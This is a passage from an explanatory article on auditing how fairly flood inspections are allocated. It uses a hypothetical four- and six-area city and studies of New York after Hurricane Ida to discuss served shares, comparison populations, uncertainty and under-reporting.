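The served share counts people, regardless of how much service each of them received. Statistics on welfare programmes measure people and amounts separately. In the World Bank's *Expenditure and program size indicators*, "beneficiary incidence" is a group's percentage of a programme's participants, and "benefit incidence" is its percentage of the money paid out. Coady and colleagues point out that the two are equal only if every participant receives the same amount.

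Inspections rarely meet that condition. If Dockside and Kingsmead each get one day of a crew's time and we divide each day equally among the area's residents, the group receives 0.75 of a day in Dockside and 0.10 in Kingsmead, which is 42.5 percent of the total. This is the plain average from before, and it measures the group's share of crew time when every area gets the same amount. We can validly compare this share with 54 percent, and it is lower. The group is over-represented among the people served but receives less than its share of the service, because most of its served members live in Dockside, where four times as many people share the crew's day. If the agency gave Dockside four days for every day in Kingsmead, the group's share of crew time would be 62 percent.

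The better figure depends on the service. Crew time suits work that takes longer where more people live, such as checking basements one by one, while a count of residents suits repairs to a shared drain.

### Living in a served area and being helped

None of these measures shows whether a visit helped the residents it counts as served.

Suppose the agency now inspects all four areas. The served share is 54 percent, so the gap is zero. Each visit helps a tenth of the area's residents, or 1,000 people in total. But the crews work mainly along the larger roads, where fewer members of the group live. Members of the group are 100 of the 400 people helped in Dockside, 20 of 200 in Parkview, 75 of 300 in Millbrook and 5 of 100 in Kingsmead. The group therefore makes up 54 percent of the residents served but 20 percent of the residents helped.

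Ecological inference means drawing conclusions about individuals from area totals. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the usual methods. One method, the neighbourhood model, averages the outcomes of all areas, weighting each by the number of group members who live there. If the outcome is one for a served area and zero for any other, the result is exactly the group's coverage. The paper shows that the neighbourhood model is unbiased only if group members and their neighbours in the same area have the same outcomes on average. This is true by definition if the outcome is living in a served area, but it is a strong assumption if the outcome is getting help.

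The main alternative, ecological regression, fits a line relating each area's outcome to the group's percentage there. It allows for differences between neighbours but assumes that members of the same group fare equally well in every area, regardless of how many others of their group live there. This makes it a poor choice for auditing inspections, since the audit is meant to find out whether areas with many disadvantaged residents get fewer inspections. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) relaxes the assumption to cover only areas with similar other recorded characteristics. An auditor would still need to know all the characteristics that link an area's make-up to its chance of an inspection.

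A more cautious method is to calculate the full range of shares that the totals allow. If crews help half the residents of Dockside and half of Kingsmead, they help 2,500 people. In Dockside, at most 1,000 of the 2,000 people helped can be from outside the group, so between 1,000 and 2,000 are members. In Kingsmead, between 0 and 100 of the people helped are members. The group's share of the help could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 84 percent. When crews help only a tenth of each area, as in the example with all four areas, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent, so the totals don't narrow down the group's share at all.

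An auditor who knows something about how the service works can narrow the range. Elzayn and colleagues do this by assuming only the direction of a difference. In the Dockside and Kingsmead example, if the auditor has good reason to think that group members are no more likely to be helped than their neighbours in the same area, the upper limit falls from 84 percent to 62 percent, the served share. A small sample of individual records could provide evidence for that assumption. In their study of vaccination among Democrats and Republicans, Elzayn and colleagues used records for about a million people to check the direction of the differences, without treating the sample as representative of the country.

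Living in an area where a service runs does not guarantee receiving it, as the Swedish home visits show. Where the programme ran, on average only 31 percent of an area's young children were registered at a participating health centre, because families choose their centre. Flores and colleagues had no records of which families received visits, so they scored each area by this percentage. Counting every child in those areas as served would have overstated the programme's reach about threefold. The researchers also found slightly lower scores in areas where vulnerable and better-off families lived side by side.

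### How certain is the share?

Once an agency has drawn up its list, the served share is a count, and its only uncertainty is the sampling error in the census figures. The ranking is uncertain, however, because Dockside and Millbrook may have such similar inferred probabilities that slightly different reporting rates, which fit the data equally well, would put Millbrook ahead.

A Bayesian model lets an auditor measure the uncertainty in each group's share, because it produces many sets of plausible parameter values, called draws from the posterior distribution. Upfill-Brown, Lyons and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive spatial risk model of poliovirus to aid prioritization and hasten eradication*, used such draws to assess how confidently they could rank Nigeria's 774 districts by polio risk. They took 1,000 draws, ranked the districts separately for each, and estimated the probability that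 each district belonged in the top group. An auditor would then only need to calculate each group's share of the inspections from each draw's list.

In the four-area city, 1,000 draws might give these results:

| Top two areas | Number of draws | Served share |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsmead and Dockside | 500 | 62% |
| Kingsmead and Millbrook | 300 | 47.5% |
| Dockside and Millbrook | 200 | 69% |

The group's average served share is 59 percent, and it has a surplus in 70 percent of the draws. The auditor would report 62 percent for the list the agency used, and add that the group has no surplus in the other 30 percent of draws, so the surplus depends on a ranking the data can't determine.

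The flood model that Agostini and colleagues fitted needs an extra calculation. Each round of its sampler marks every area as either flooded or dry, so ranking the areas by a single round would leave hundreds tied. The auditor can instead hold the parameters from one round fixed and simulate many flood maps that agree with the reports. The fraction of maps in which an area floods is its flood probability for that round. Repeating this for a few hundred rounds takes some computing time but no new data.

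Another common way to measure uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws areas at random from the original list, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculates the result. Agostini and colleagues used it for the accuracy of their predictions. It is less suited to the served share because it shows how the result might vary if the city's areas were a random sample from a larger collection, and the agency already has every area in the city. If a resampled list included Dockside twice and left out Millbrook, even the reference share would change, to 60 percent. The bootstrap also leaves each area's inferred probability unchanged, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether Dockside belongs above Millbrook. Jafta and colleagues note that standard resampling can also fail when outcomes in different places depend on one another, as floods do.

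Neither method shows how large a gap could arise by chance under an even-handed rule. If the agency chose two of the four areas by lottery, the served share could be anywhere from 20 to 69 percent, and two of the six possible pairs would give the group a surplus of at least 8 points. With 100 areas the range would be much narrower, but it would still depend on the city. In simulations by Jafta and colleagues, an audit meant to accuse 5 percent of fair systems wrongly accused up to 21 percent when it used a threshold from another population. Setting the threshold separately for each population brought the figure to between 3.4 and 6.2 percent. (Their measure compares pairs of similar individuals, but a fixed limit on the share gap would have the same weakness.)

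For floods, the lottery should also pick areas in clusters. A storm tends to hit adjoining areas, which often have similar residents, so the served share varies more from storm to storm than it would if the lottery picked scattered areas. When Jafta and colleagues left legitimate clustering out of their benchmark, the audit wrongly flagged 15.9 percent of fair systems as unfair.

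## Which population should the shares be compared with?

The comparison population depends on what the auditor wants to judge. To judge the model's ranking, the auditor would use the residents of unreported areas, since those are the areas the model ranked. To judge the agency's response as a whole, the auditor would use the residents of every area eligible for the service, including areas that got a crew because someone reported a flood there. To judge whether a group gets its share of what the city provides, the auditor would use the population of the whole city, which includes people the eligibility rules exclude.

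The choice of comparison population can turn a surplus into a shortfall. None of the areas in the four-area city had reported flooding, but suppose that two more areas, Highfield and Ashby, did, and that the agency sent a crew to each without needing a model.

| Area | Residents | Percentage in the disadvantaged group | Members of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highfield (reported) | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
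| Ashby (reported) | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| The four unreported areas | 10,000 | 54% | 5,400 |
| Whole city | 20,000 | 34.5% | 6,900 |

If the agency sends its two remaining crews to Parkview and Millbrook, the group's served share in the unreported areas is 46 percent. That is 11.5 points above the group's share of the city and 8 points below its share of the unreported areas. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with the unreported areas can be used to assess the ranking, because the model could not choose Highfield or Ashby.

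Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, describe a similar problem with text written by language models. They asked six models to invent a chief executive in the United States, and 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0 percent of actual US chief executives and 49.8 percent of US residents, and an equal split would be 50 percent. Zheng and colleagues call any such figure a comparator, and call it a "target" only if somebody has adopted it as the standard for a stated use. By that definition, a group's share of the population is only a comparator until the agency explains why its inspections should match it.

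### Why look only at unreported areas?

In New York, Agostini and colleagues compared their hypothetical inspections with the residents of tracts that had no flood reports. This makes sense because the agency already knows about the reported tracts, so the model can only make a difference in the rest. The model also gives every reported tract a flood probability of one, so an agency that ranked the whole city and had 100 inspections would have used them all on the 177 reported tracts. The homogeneous and heterogeneous models would then have produced the same list, apart from how ties were broken, and the auditor could not have compared them.

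Similar reasoning appears in American civil rights law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* advises investigators who suspect that a policy harms one racial group more than another to compare, ideally, people within "the total group to which the policy was applied". The manual cites a 1984 case in which an apartment complex stopped accepting children in one of its buildings. Eviction notices went to 54.3 percent of the building's non-white households and 14.1 percent of its white ones. The court held that the policy's small effect on Black residents of the wider community was irrelevant, because the policy covered only that building.

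(The department no longer investigates such claims. In December 2025 it removed liability for unintended disproportionate effects from its rules for federally funded programmes, as Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* The manual is still a useful guide to how courts have chosen comparison populations.)

In other cases that the U.S. Department of Justice cites, the chosen population was too narrow. Xerox employees who alleged company-wide age discrimination offered statistics from their own work units, which the court found inadequate. Another court refused to judge a transit expansion plan by its effect on minority bus riders alone, because the plan affected everyone who used the transit system. The population has to match the decision in dispute. If residents object to how the model ranked their areas,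 the auditor should look at unreported areas. If they object that the city sends crews first to whoever calls, the comparison has to include both reported and unreported areas, because that decision covers both.

### How reporting decides who is in the rest

An auditor who looks only at unreported areas accepts a division of the city that unequal reporting helped create. In the six-area city, the disadvantaged group makes up 15 percent of residents in the reported areas and 54 percent in the unreported ones. Highfield and Ashby may have flooded worst, or their residents may be quicker to call. Either way, the inequality in reports doesn't count against the agency in this audit. If crews could serve half of every unreported area, the share gap there would be zero, but the group would make up only 28 percent of everyone served, compared with 34.5 percent of the city.

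There is good evidence that reporting sorts residents in this way. *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection* (Franchi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 926,212 dashcam images from a storm that flooded New York on September 29, 2023. A vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images) picked out the images that seemed to show more than a foot of standing water. A spatial model then estimated each tract's flood risk from these results and a sample of images that a researcher had checked by hand. About a million people lived in tracts with a high estimated risk, 433,079 of them in tracts with no flood reports. At the same estimated risk, tracts were more likely to have a report if they had higher incomes, more white or Asian residents, or fewer Hispanic residents.

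The risk estimates are imperfect. Only about two-thirds of the images that the vision-language model marked as flooded showed a flood. The spatial model's inputs can also include 311 complaints, which makes its estimates a less independent check on those complaints. But Franchi and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the estimated risk with a record of whether a person had confirmed a flooded image in the tract.

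A group may be missing from the comparison entirely. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona's public employment agency using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. People aged 55 and over were 15.6 percent of the city's labour force, but the records contained none of them. Comparing hires with registered candidates would have shown no gap for this group, which made up zero percent of both. Galdón-Clavell noticed the absence by comparing the records with the labour force, but could not tell whether older people had not registered, whether searches or employers' requirements had excluded them, or whether someone had removed them from the data.

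A policy can affect who enters the pool used to evaluate it. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court noted that people who know they cannot meet an employer's standards may never apply, so the actual applicants may not represent the potential ones. The U.S. Department of Justice advises that anyone claiming a policy shaped the pool must estimate what the pool would have looked like without it. Flood reports could be affected in a similar way if residents stop calling after earlier calls brought no crew. An auditor could use estimated reporting rates to simulate which areas would have sent reports if every area had the same rate, and compare the resulting pool with the real one. The result would depend on the accuracy of the estimated rates, so it is better as a supplement to the simple shares than as a replacement.

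### Combining reported and unreported areas

Suppose the agency sends its two remaining crews to Dockside and Kingsmead. The group's served share in the unreported areas is 62 percent, comfortably above its reference share of 54 percent. But the agency has also served Highfield and Ashby, so the combined share is

(1,000 + 500 + 3,000 + 100) / (5,000 + 5,000 + 4,000 + 1,000) = 4,600 / 15,000 = 30.7%

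This share is 3.8 points below the group's share of the city's population. Two-thirds of the group's members live in areas that got a visit, compared with 79 percent of other residents.

A better ranking could do little about this. The agency serves 5,000 people in the unreported areas, and the group would have to make up 73.5 percent of them for the combined share to reach 34.5 percent. Even Dockside is only 75 percent disadvantaged. Of the six pairs of unreported areas, only Dockside and Millbrook would bring the combined share above the city's, at 37.1 percent, so a lottery among the pairs would have left the group short five times out of six.

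Jafta and colleagues recommend judging a disparity against the results that a fair system would give for the same people. To judge the ranking, the fair system has to keep Highfield and Ashby on the list and draw lots only for the other two places. By that standard, the combined shortfall is no evidence of a biased ranking. The shortfall comes mostly from the policy of serving every reported area first, and the agency could remove it without changing the model. If the agency added a third crew for the unreported areas, that crew would go to Millbrook, the next on the list, and the combined share would rise to 35.6 percent.

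In a real city, visits that follow reports may make up most of the total even when few areas have reported. If New York had sent a crew to each of the 177 tracts that reported flooding in the first hours after Ida, and to 100 more tracts chosen by the model, 64 percent of the visits would have followed reports. But the reference share would be nearly the same whether the auditor used the unreported areas or the whole city. The gap between those two reference shares equals the fraction of residents who live in reported areas, multiplied by the difference in the group's percentage between unreported and reported areas. In the six-area city, that is 0.5 × (54 − 15), or 19.5 points. With 8 percent of residents in reported areas, as in New York if tracts had equal populations, the same 39-point difference would shift the reference share by only about 3 points. In that case, whether to count the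 visits that followed reports matters more than which population to compare with.

Different stages of a service can also favour different groups. Laufer, Pierson and Garg (2022), in *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, examined how New York's parks department handled residents' requests about street trees. They used a different population for each stage: all reports for inspections, inspected reports for work orders, and reports with a work order for completed work. At the same level of risk, inspections went disproportionately to lower-income neighbourhoods, but work orders and completed work went disproportionately to higher-income ones. An auditor who looked only at inspections would have concluded that the department favoured poorer areas. The results are preliminary and come from part of the data. All three populations consisted of reports, so no test covered dangerous trees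 that nobody had reported.

### When does an area count as unreported?

An area that has sent no report after four hours may send one the next day, so the auditor should sort areas by what the agency knew when it ranked them. Suppose the agency inspects Dockside and Kingsmead on the first night, and a Dockside resident reports a flood the following morning. If the auditor uses the morning's reports, Dockside moves into the report channel. The remaining unreported areas are Parkview, Millbrook and Kingsmead, where the group makes up 40 percent of residents. Of these, the model selected only Kingsmead, where the group makes up 10 percent. The 8-point surplus has become a 30-point shortfall, although the crews went to the same places. The combined share is still 30.7 percent, because it doesn't depend on which channel a visit came through.

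This kind of movement was common after Ida. Agostini and colleagues counted 177 tracts that sent reports in about the first four hours and 346 that did so in the rest of the week. Some tracts may have reported in both periods, but at least 169 of the 346 were reporting for the first time. So between 8 and 17 percent of the tracts that had not reported when the model ranked them sent a report within days.

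Another reason not to sort areas by later reports is that inspections can affect those reports. If a crew clears a blocked drain before anybody calls, the area may stay unreported because the agency served it. An agency that updates its ranking as reports come in should save the list of unreported areas with each update, so that an auditor can compare each set of choices with the areas available at the time.

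The combined share also needs a date, because its gap is zero once crews have visited all six areas, however long Dockside waited. Calculating it after four hours, a day and a week would show whether a group gets its share only at the end. Laufer and colleagues found delays of this kind for street trees. At the same level of risk, they found, a neighbourhood with 10 percent higher income waited about half a day less for an inspection and about two days less for the work that followed.

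The pattern may also change between storms. In Barcelona, according to Galdón-Clavell, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit of either year alone would not have shown the change.

### A procedure for the audit

The auditor should choose the comparison populations and the cut-off time before calculating any shares. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) recommends defining the population at the start and wording the conclusions to fit the people the data cover. A finding about unreported areas can then support a claim about the model's ranking, but not a claim that the city's response was proportionate.

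The auditor then reports the group's share in the unreported areas, its share through the report channel, and the two combined. If the agency inspects Dockside and Kingsmead, the results are:

| Visits counted | Residents served | Served share | Comparison population | Reference share | Share gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 5,000 | 62% | Residents of unreported areas | 54% | +8 |
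| Made because of a report | 10,000 | 15% | Residents of all eligible areas | 34.5% | −19.5 |
| All visits | 15,000 | 30.7% | Residents of all eligible areas | 34.5% | −3.8 |

Comparing the visits prompted by reports with only the reported areas would be pointless, because the agency served all of those areas and the gap would always be zero.

Finally, the auditor should state who was outside the system's scope. So far, everyone in the six-area city has been eligible, but suppose a port authority owns the drains in Dockside and the agency's crews may not inspect them. (Such exclusions do occur. A US initiative against water pollution, for example, left out some facilities.) The crews go to Highfield, Ashby, Parkview and Millbrook, and the group makes up 25.3 percent of the people served. That is slightly above its 24.4 percent share of the eligible areas, so the agency seems to have treated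 the group fairly. But 25.3 percent is also 9 points below the group's share of the city, because 3,000 of the city's 6,900 disadvantaged residents live in Dockside. The auditor should therefore list Dockside as out of scope, give its population and make-up, and state that the port authority is responsible for its drains.

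## What did the audit of flood inspections in New York find?

The audit found that a model with different reporting rates for different areas would have distributed inspections after Hurricane Ida more in line with the population than a model with a single rate. Agostini and colleagues calculated this from the city's real flood reports. No agency used the models' rankings or sent anyone to the selected tracts, so the results don't show whom New York actually served.

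Ida brought the heaviest hour of rain in the city's history and killed at least 13 people there. The deaths were very unevenly distributed by socioeconomic status.

### Four rankings of the same tracts

Agostini and colleagues used residents' 311 reports of street flooding from September 1 to September 8, 2021, across 2,221 census tracts. They fitted their models to about the first four hours of reports, from 177 tracts, and tested the predictions on the later ones, from 346 tracts. The models depend on links between neighbouring tracts, and New York is partly built on islands, so the team also added links across the water where needed, for example between Staten Island and Brooklyn.

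The audit compared the heterogeneous and homogeneous reporting models with two simpler baselines, a Gaussian process and the fraction of neighbours that reported. Neither baseline distinguishes a flood from a report.

Each model ranked the 2,044 tracts that had not yet reported, and the top 100, about one in twenty, received a hypothetical inspection. New York's tracts have roughly 4,000 residents each, so these 100 would hold about 400,000 people, and one percentage point of the served share represents about 4,000 people.

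### Who lived in the selected tracts

The homogeneous model gave lower priority to non-white residents and to residents without a high-school degree than the heterogeneous model did. Under the heterogeneous model, each group's share of the residents served was closer to its share of the population in unreported tracts. Agostini and colleagues found the same pattern for residents below the poverty level and for renters.

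They published the shares as charts, without a table of values. Their census data give a rough idea of the levels, though. In the average New York tract, about 70 percent of residents are not white, 17.4 percent have no high-school degree and 16.4 percent live in poverty, while renters occupy 61 percent of households. (These are plain averages over all tracts, so the true reference shares will differ somewhat.)

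The pattern did not depend on having exactly 100 inspections. Agostini and colleagues repeated the calculation for up to 200 tracts, and after some noise at the shortest lengths, the heterogeneous model's shares stayed closer to the population shares than the homogeneous model's did. Short lists are noisier because each tract has more effect on the result. If all tracts have equal populations, replacing one that is 30 percent non-white with one that is 90 percent non-white changes the non-white share of people served by 2.4 percentage points on a list of 25, but by only 0.3 points on a list of 200.

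When tracts tied on the neighbour average, Agostini and colleagues divided the last places on the inspection list equally among them. For example, if 90 tracts scored higher and 30 tied for the remaining ten places, each of the 30 would count as a third of an inspection. This produces a smooth curve that no real list of inspections could follow exactly.

The four groups overlap, so agreement across them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate. A tract with many poor residents often also has many renters and many people without a high-school degree, so a ranking that moves such tracts up will raise the served shares of several groups at once.

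Agostini and colleagues gave confidence intervals for how well the models predicted reports, but no measure of uncertainty for the served shares. The percentage of white residents has a standard deviation of 27.3 points across New York's tracts, so if 100 unreported tracts were picked by lottery, their non-white share would usually be within about five or six points of the reference share. For residents without a high-school degree, the range would be two or three points either way. A gap within these ranges would be weak evidence that a ranking disfavours the group. The ranges don't apply to the difference between two models, because both ranked the same tracts using the same reports and their lists may have had many tracts in common. To measure the uncertainty in that difference, an auditor would need to recalculate both lists from many draws of the models' parameters.

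The Gaussian process also came close to the population shares. Agostini and colleagues explain that it selected tracts almost at random, and a random selection matches the population on average. An agency that chose its model only by how closely the shares matched might therefore have chosen one that was little use for finding floods. For this reason, the researchers considered the allocation together with a test of prediction.

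### Predicting the later reports

The test measured how well each model, fitted to data from the first few hours, predicted which tracts would report during the rest of the week. The AUC scores therefore show how well the models distinguished tracts that later reported from tracts that didn't, rather than flooded tracts from dry ones.

| Model | AUC for later reports | Root-mean-square error | Served shares of disadvantaged groups |
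|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous reporting | 0.680 | 0.355 | Closer to the population |
| Homogeneous reporting | 0.682 | 0.360 | Further from the population |
| Gaussian process | 0.629 | 0.417 | Closer to the population |
| Neighbour average | 0.647 | 0.395 | Further from the population |

The AUCs of the two reporting models differed by only 0.002, far less than the uncertainty in either score (the 95 percent interval for the heterogeneous model runs from 0.646 to 0.713), and Agostini and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Both models did significantly better than the two baselines. So in this test, bringing the shares of inspections closer to the shares of population did not measurably reduce predictive accuracy.

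The heterogeneous model had a lower root-mean-square error than the homogeneous model, and the difference was statistically significant but tiny. This error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened, and it gives large misses the most weight. For comparison, giving every tract the same 15.6 percent chance, the actual share (346 of 2,221 tracts), would have produced an error of 0.363 over the whole city. By this measure, the reporting models' probabilities were hardly better than a flat guess, although a flat guess cannot rank tracts and would score only 0.5 on AUC.

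Agostini and colleagues argue that predicting reports better would make inspections more efficient. That is plausible for the improvement over the baselines. But the test can't show which reporting model was better at finding floods, because it measures only how well each model predicted reports.

The Gaussian process was also less random than described. Its AUC of 0.629 is well above chance, so it had some ability to predict where reports would come from. The description fits its performance on the simulated floods better.

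### Reporting rates over three storms

The heterogeneous model produced a different list because its estimated reporting rates varied by tract, from about 0.1 to about 0.9. The rates were low in the Bronx and relatively high on the Upper West Side and Upper East Side of Manhattan, even though few reports came from those two neighborhoods.

To find patterns that held across storms, Agostini and colleagues also fitted the model to Hurricane Henri (August 2021) and Tropical Storm Ophelia (September 2023), and pooled the demographic coefficients from all three storms. They let the overall level of flooding, the strength of clustering and the general willingness to report differ between storms. Averaged over the city, the pooled reporting rate for white residents was 24 percent higher than for Black residents, 18 percent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 percent higher than for Asian residents.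 Tracts with more residents, a larger white share or more owner-occupied homes had higher reporting rates, and the association with the white share remained after they controlled for the other five characteristics.

Pooling combines the evidence about each coefficient and counts the prior distribution once instead of three times. Suppose each storm gives a coefficient of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 percent interval for each storm runs from about −0.09 to 0.69, which includes zero. The pooled precision (one divided by the variance) is 3 × 25 − 2 × 4, or 67, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12. The pooled estimate is 0.34, with an interval from about 0.10 to 0.58, which excludes zero.

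Pooling storms reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a mistake that recurs in every storm, and the narrower interval makes the mistaken result look more certain. One such mistake could be confusing a tract that floods often because it is large with a tract whose residents report readily.

The percentages are relative differences, so 24 percent could mean rates of 49.6 and 40 percent. Their size also depends on the intercept, the part of the formula that sets the general level of reporting. Agostini and colleagues left the intercept out when they calculated pooled rates, which fixes the rate of an average tract at 50 percent. Two tracts with pooled rates of 55 and 44.4 percent would then differ by 24 percent. With an intercept of −2, their rates would be 14.2 and 9.7 percent, a difference of 46 percent. With an intercept of +2, the difference would be 5 percent. The same tract has the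 higher rate in each case, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

The estimated rates ranked tracts similarly from storm to storm. The rank correlation was 0.94 between Ida and Henri and 0.83 between Ida and Ophelia. But each storm's rates come from a formula with six fixed characteristics, so the high correlations mainly reflect similar coefficients. When Agostini and colleagues used grid cells instead of tracts, the correlation between Ida and Ophelia fell to 0.53.

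Agostini and colleagues also compared their pooled reporting rates with estimates that Liu, Bhandaram and Garg made in 2023 from duplicate reports of fallen trees. The correlation was only 0.13. Agostini and colleagues attribute this to the different problem and method, which is reasonable, since people may report a flooded street and a fallen tree for different reasons. A city therefore shouldn't use reporting rates from another type of complaint for floods without checking them.

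### A newer model finds the opposite for race

Qin, Jia and Farzan (2026), in *A Latent Model of Street-Level Urban Flood Prediction Using Open Data*, estimated that flood reporting rates in New York were lower in tracts with a larger share of white residents and higher in tracts with more renters. Agostini and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. Both models separate floods from reports, but Qin, Jia and Farzan's predicts floods on individual street segments from rainfall, tides, elevation, slope and the layout of the street network. They fitted it to records from October 2020 to December 2024.

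If that is right, the correction in the Ida exercise moved inspections in the wrong direction. The served shares would still have come closer to the population shares, because that comparison doesn't depend on where the floods were. The heterogeneous model served more disadvantaged residents because it estimated that their areas report less, so the allocation result shows an improvement only if the estimated reporting rates are right.

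The newer model improves on the one used for Ida by letting low-lying streets flood more often than high ones, whereas the Ida model gives both the same baseline. But there are reasons to be cautious about its result on race. The coefficients are small. The coefficient of −0.051 for the white share lowers the reporting rate by at most 1.3 percentage points per unit, and a unit is probably one standard deviation. Qin and colleagues also averaged the coefficients over 22 windows of 30 months each, and successive windows shared nearly all their data, so the published margins of error are likely to be too narrow. Finally, the description of the street network may identify which neighbourhood a street segment is in, in which case the model could attribute part of a difference in reporting between neighbourhoods to flooding.

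Other evidence favours the earlier result. Balachandar and colleagues, using inspection ratings, and Franchi and colleagues, using dashcam images, both found evidence of more reporting in whiter tracts. The dashcam images showed floods directly, in the September 2023 storm that Agostini and colleagues included in their pooled rates. Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg co-authored both studies and the Ida audit, so the teams are not fully independent, but inspection ratings and street images are quite different kinds of evidence from reports by neighbours. It seems more likely than not that whiter areas of New York report floods more readily. How much more is uncertain, and the result for renters has less support.

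Qin and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the types of request they included and how they built the model. Fitting both models to the same reports would help separate these explanations. Recalculating the list of 100 tracts with each set of reporting rates would show how much the allocation result depends on those rates.

### No settled record of where Ida flooded

A complete map of the flooding would resolve most of these doubts, but Agostini and colleagues didn't have one. The city has maps of where heavy rain should collect. Negri, Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Use of Citizen-Science Data as a Proxy for Flood Risk*, compared one of these maps with the flood-related 311 requests that New Yorkers made during Ida. For each tract, they counted the requests and the tax lots (land parcels) that the map showed under at least a foot of water. The correlation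 between the two counts was 0.56. When they counted the residents of those lots instead of the lots themselves, the correlation was only 0.075, perhaps because flooding directly affects only the lowest floors of a tall building.

In 197 of the 2,079 tracts, residents made many requests although the map showed little risk. In another 320, the map showed high risk but residents made few requests. In one tract near Coney Island, for example, the map put 180 of the 416 lots under water, but the city received two requests. Negri and colleagues suggest that the map may overestimate flooding there, but under-reporting would produce the same numbers. The map also assumes slightly heavier rain than Ida's and the sea level expected in 2080, so it doesn't show the actual flooding from Ida.

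A tract near the Gowanus Canal in Brooklyn had the opposite mismatch. Residents made 21 requests, all from one block, while the map marked only nine of the tract's 506 lots as at risk. The flooding there was probably real. A model that records only whether anyone in a tract reported flooding would count those 21 requests the same as a single call, although they are much stronger evidence of a flood. Agostini and colleagues suggest that a later version could use the number of reports.

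Nobody yet knows whether the 100 tracts chosen by the heterogeneous model contained more flooded streets than the 100 chosen by the homogeneous one. The allocation results also come from a single city, with its own 311 system and pattern of segregation. In a city where poorer districts report more readily, or that is less segregated, the same correction could shift the allocation less or in the opposite direction.

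## How can the estimates be checked when true events are not recorded?

The most direct check is to send inspectors to a random sample of unreported areas and see how many had the problem. Without such a sample, researchers have used repeated reports of the same problem, scheduled inspections, and street images. Testing whether the estimates predict later reports is easier than any of these, but it is a poor guide to where the problems were.

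### Why later reports are a weak test

The predicted chance of a report is the chance of a flood multiplied by the reporting rate, so different pairs of figures can give the same prediction. For example, one model might give an area in Riverside a 20 percent chance of having flooded and an 80 percent reporting rate, while a second gives it an 80 percent chance and a 20 percent rate. Both predict a 16 percent chance of a report, so they will score the same whether or not residents report a flood later that week. But only the second model would put the area near the top of the inspection list. This is how two models in the study by Agostini and colleagues could predict later reports about equally well after Ida yet select areas with different residents.

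A model can also predict what inspectors will find after a complaint and still do badly in the field. Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), in *A Cautionary Tail*, tested a model that Washington, D.C., hoped to use to find rats that nobody had reported. They knew that reporting was uneven, so they left past 311 requests out of the model's inputs and used features such as the age of buildings, the condition of alleys and the location of parks. But they still trained the model on inspections that followed requests, and fewer than 30 percent of the city's blocks had a request in two years.

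The model did well on new requests, with an AUC of 0.71. Inspectors found rat burrows on 56 percent of the blocks that it had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and on 74 percent of those at 0.8 to 0.9. The city then inspected 100 blocks chosen from the model's predictions, whether or not anyone had complained. Inspectors found burrows on 48 percent of these blocks in the lower band and 46 percent in the higher one.

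The highest scores were clearly much too high for these blocks. The evidence that the ranking was useless is weaker, because each band contained only about 25 blocks, and with a sample that small the inspections could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points. The inspectors were also a different team from the pest controllers who answer requests. Both teams happened to visit 25 of the blocks. The pest controllers found burrows on 16 and the inspectors on 14, but only 11 blocks were on both lists. Such disagreement would make the bands look more alike, but it can't easily explain the fall from 74 to 46 percent, since the two teams found burrows about equally often.

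### What a second report reveals

A fallen tree on a public street may attract several reports. The first shows that the tree is there, and Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used the later ones to estimate how quickly people report. If nobody else reports the tree for weeks, people in that neighbourhood are probably slow to report, and the first report probably came late too.

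The method assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently at a steady average speed, λ, which makes their number follow a Poisson distribution. For each problem, the researcher starts a clock at the first report and stops it when the agency inspects or fixes the problem, or after a fixed limit, which was 100 days in the main analysis. The estimate is then

λ = number of later reports / total time on the clock

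and the average delay before a first report is 1/λ. The first report itself doesn't count. Every problem in the records has one by definition, so including it would make every neighbourhood look quicker than it is. The stopping time must not depend on future reports either. If the researcher always stopped the clock just before the second report, the count would be zero everywhere.

Suppose residents of Riverside made five further reports on ten fallen trees over a total of 200 days of observation. Then λ is 0.025 reports a day, and the average delay is 40 days. If a tree lies in the street for 20 days before someone removes it, the chance that anyone reports it in that time is 1 − exp(−0.025 × 20), or 39 percent. In Hillside, 20 further reports in 200 days would give an average delay of ten days and a reporting rate of 86 percent. A city with records of 39 fallen trees in Riverside and 86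 in Hillside could therefore estimate that each district had about 100.

Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage by roots to a sewer or pavement, the delays were 111 and 221 days. Differences between smaller areas were larger. Reports of the same kind of problem arrived about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reports also came faster from whiter, richer and more educated tracts. They came faster from tracts with more renters too, the opposite of what Agostini and colleagues estimated for floods. Balachandar and colleagues also found more reporting in areas with more renters. But the Liu and Balachandar results on renters come from looking at one demographic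 characteristic at a time, and renters often live in dense areas where more people pass each problem.

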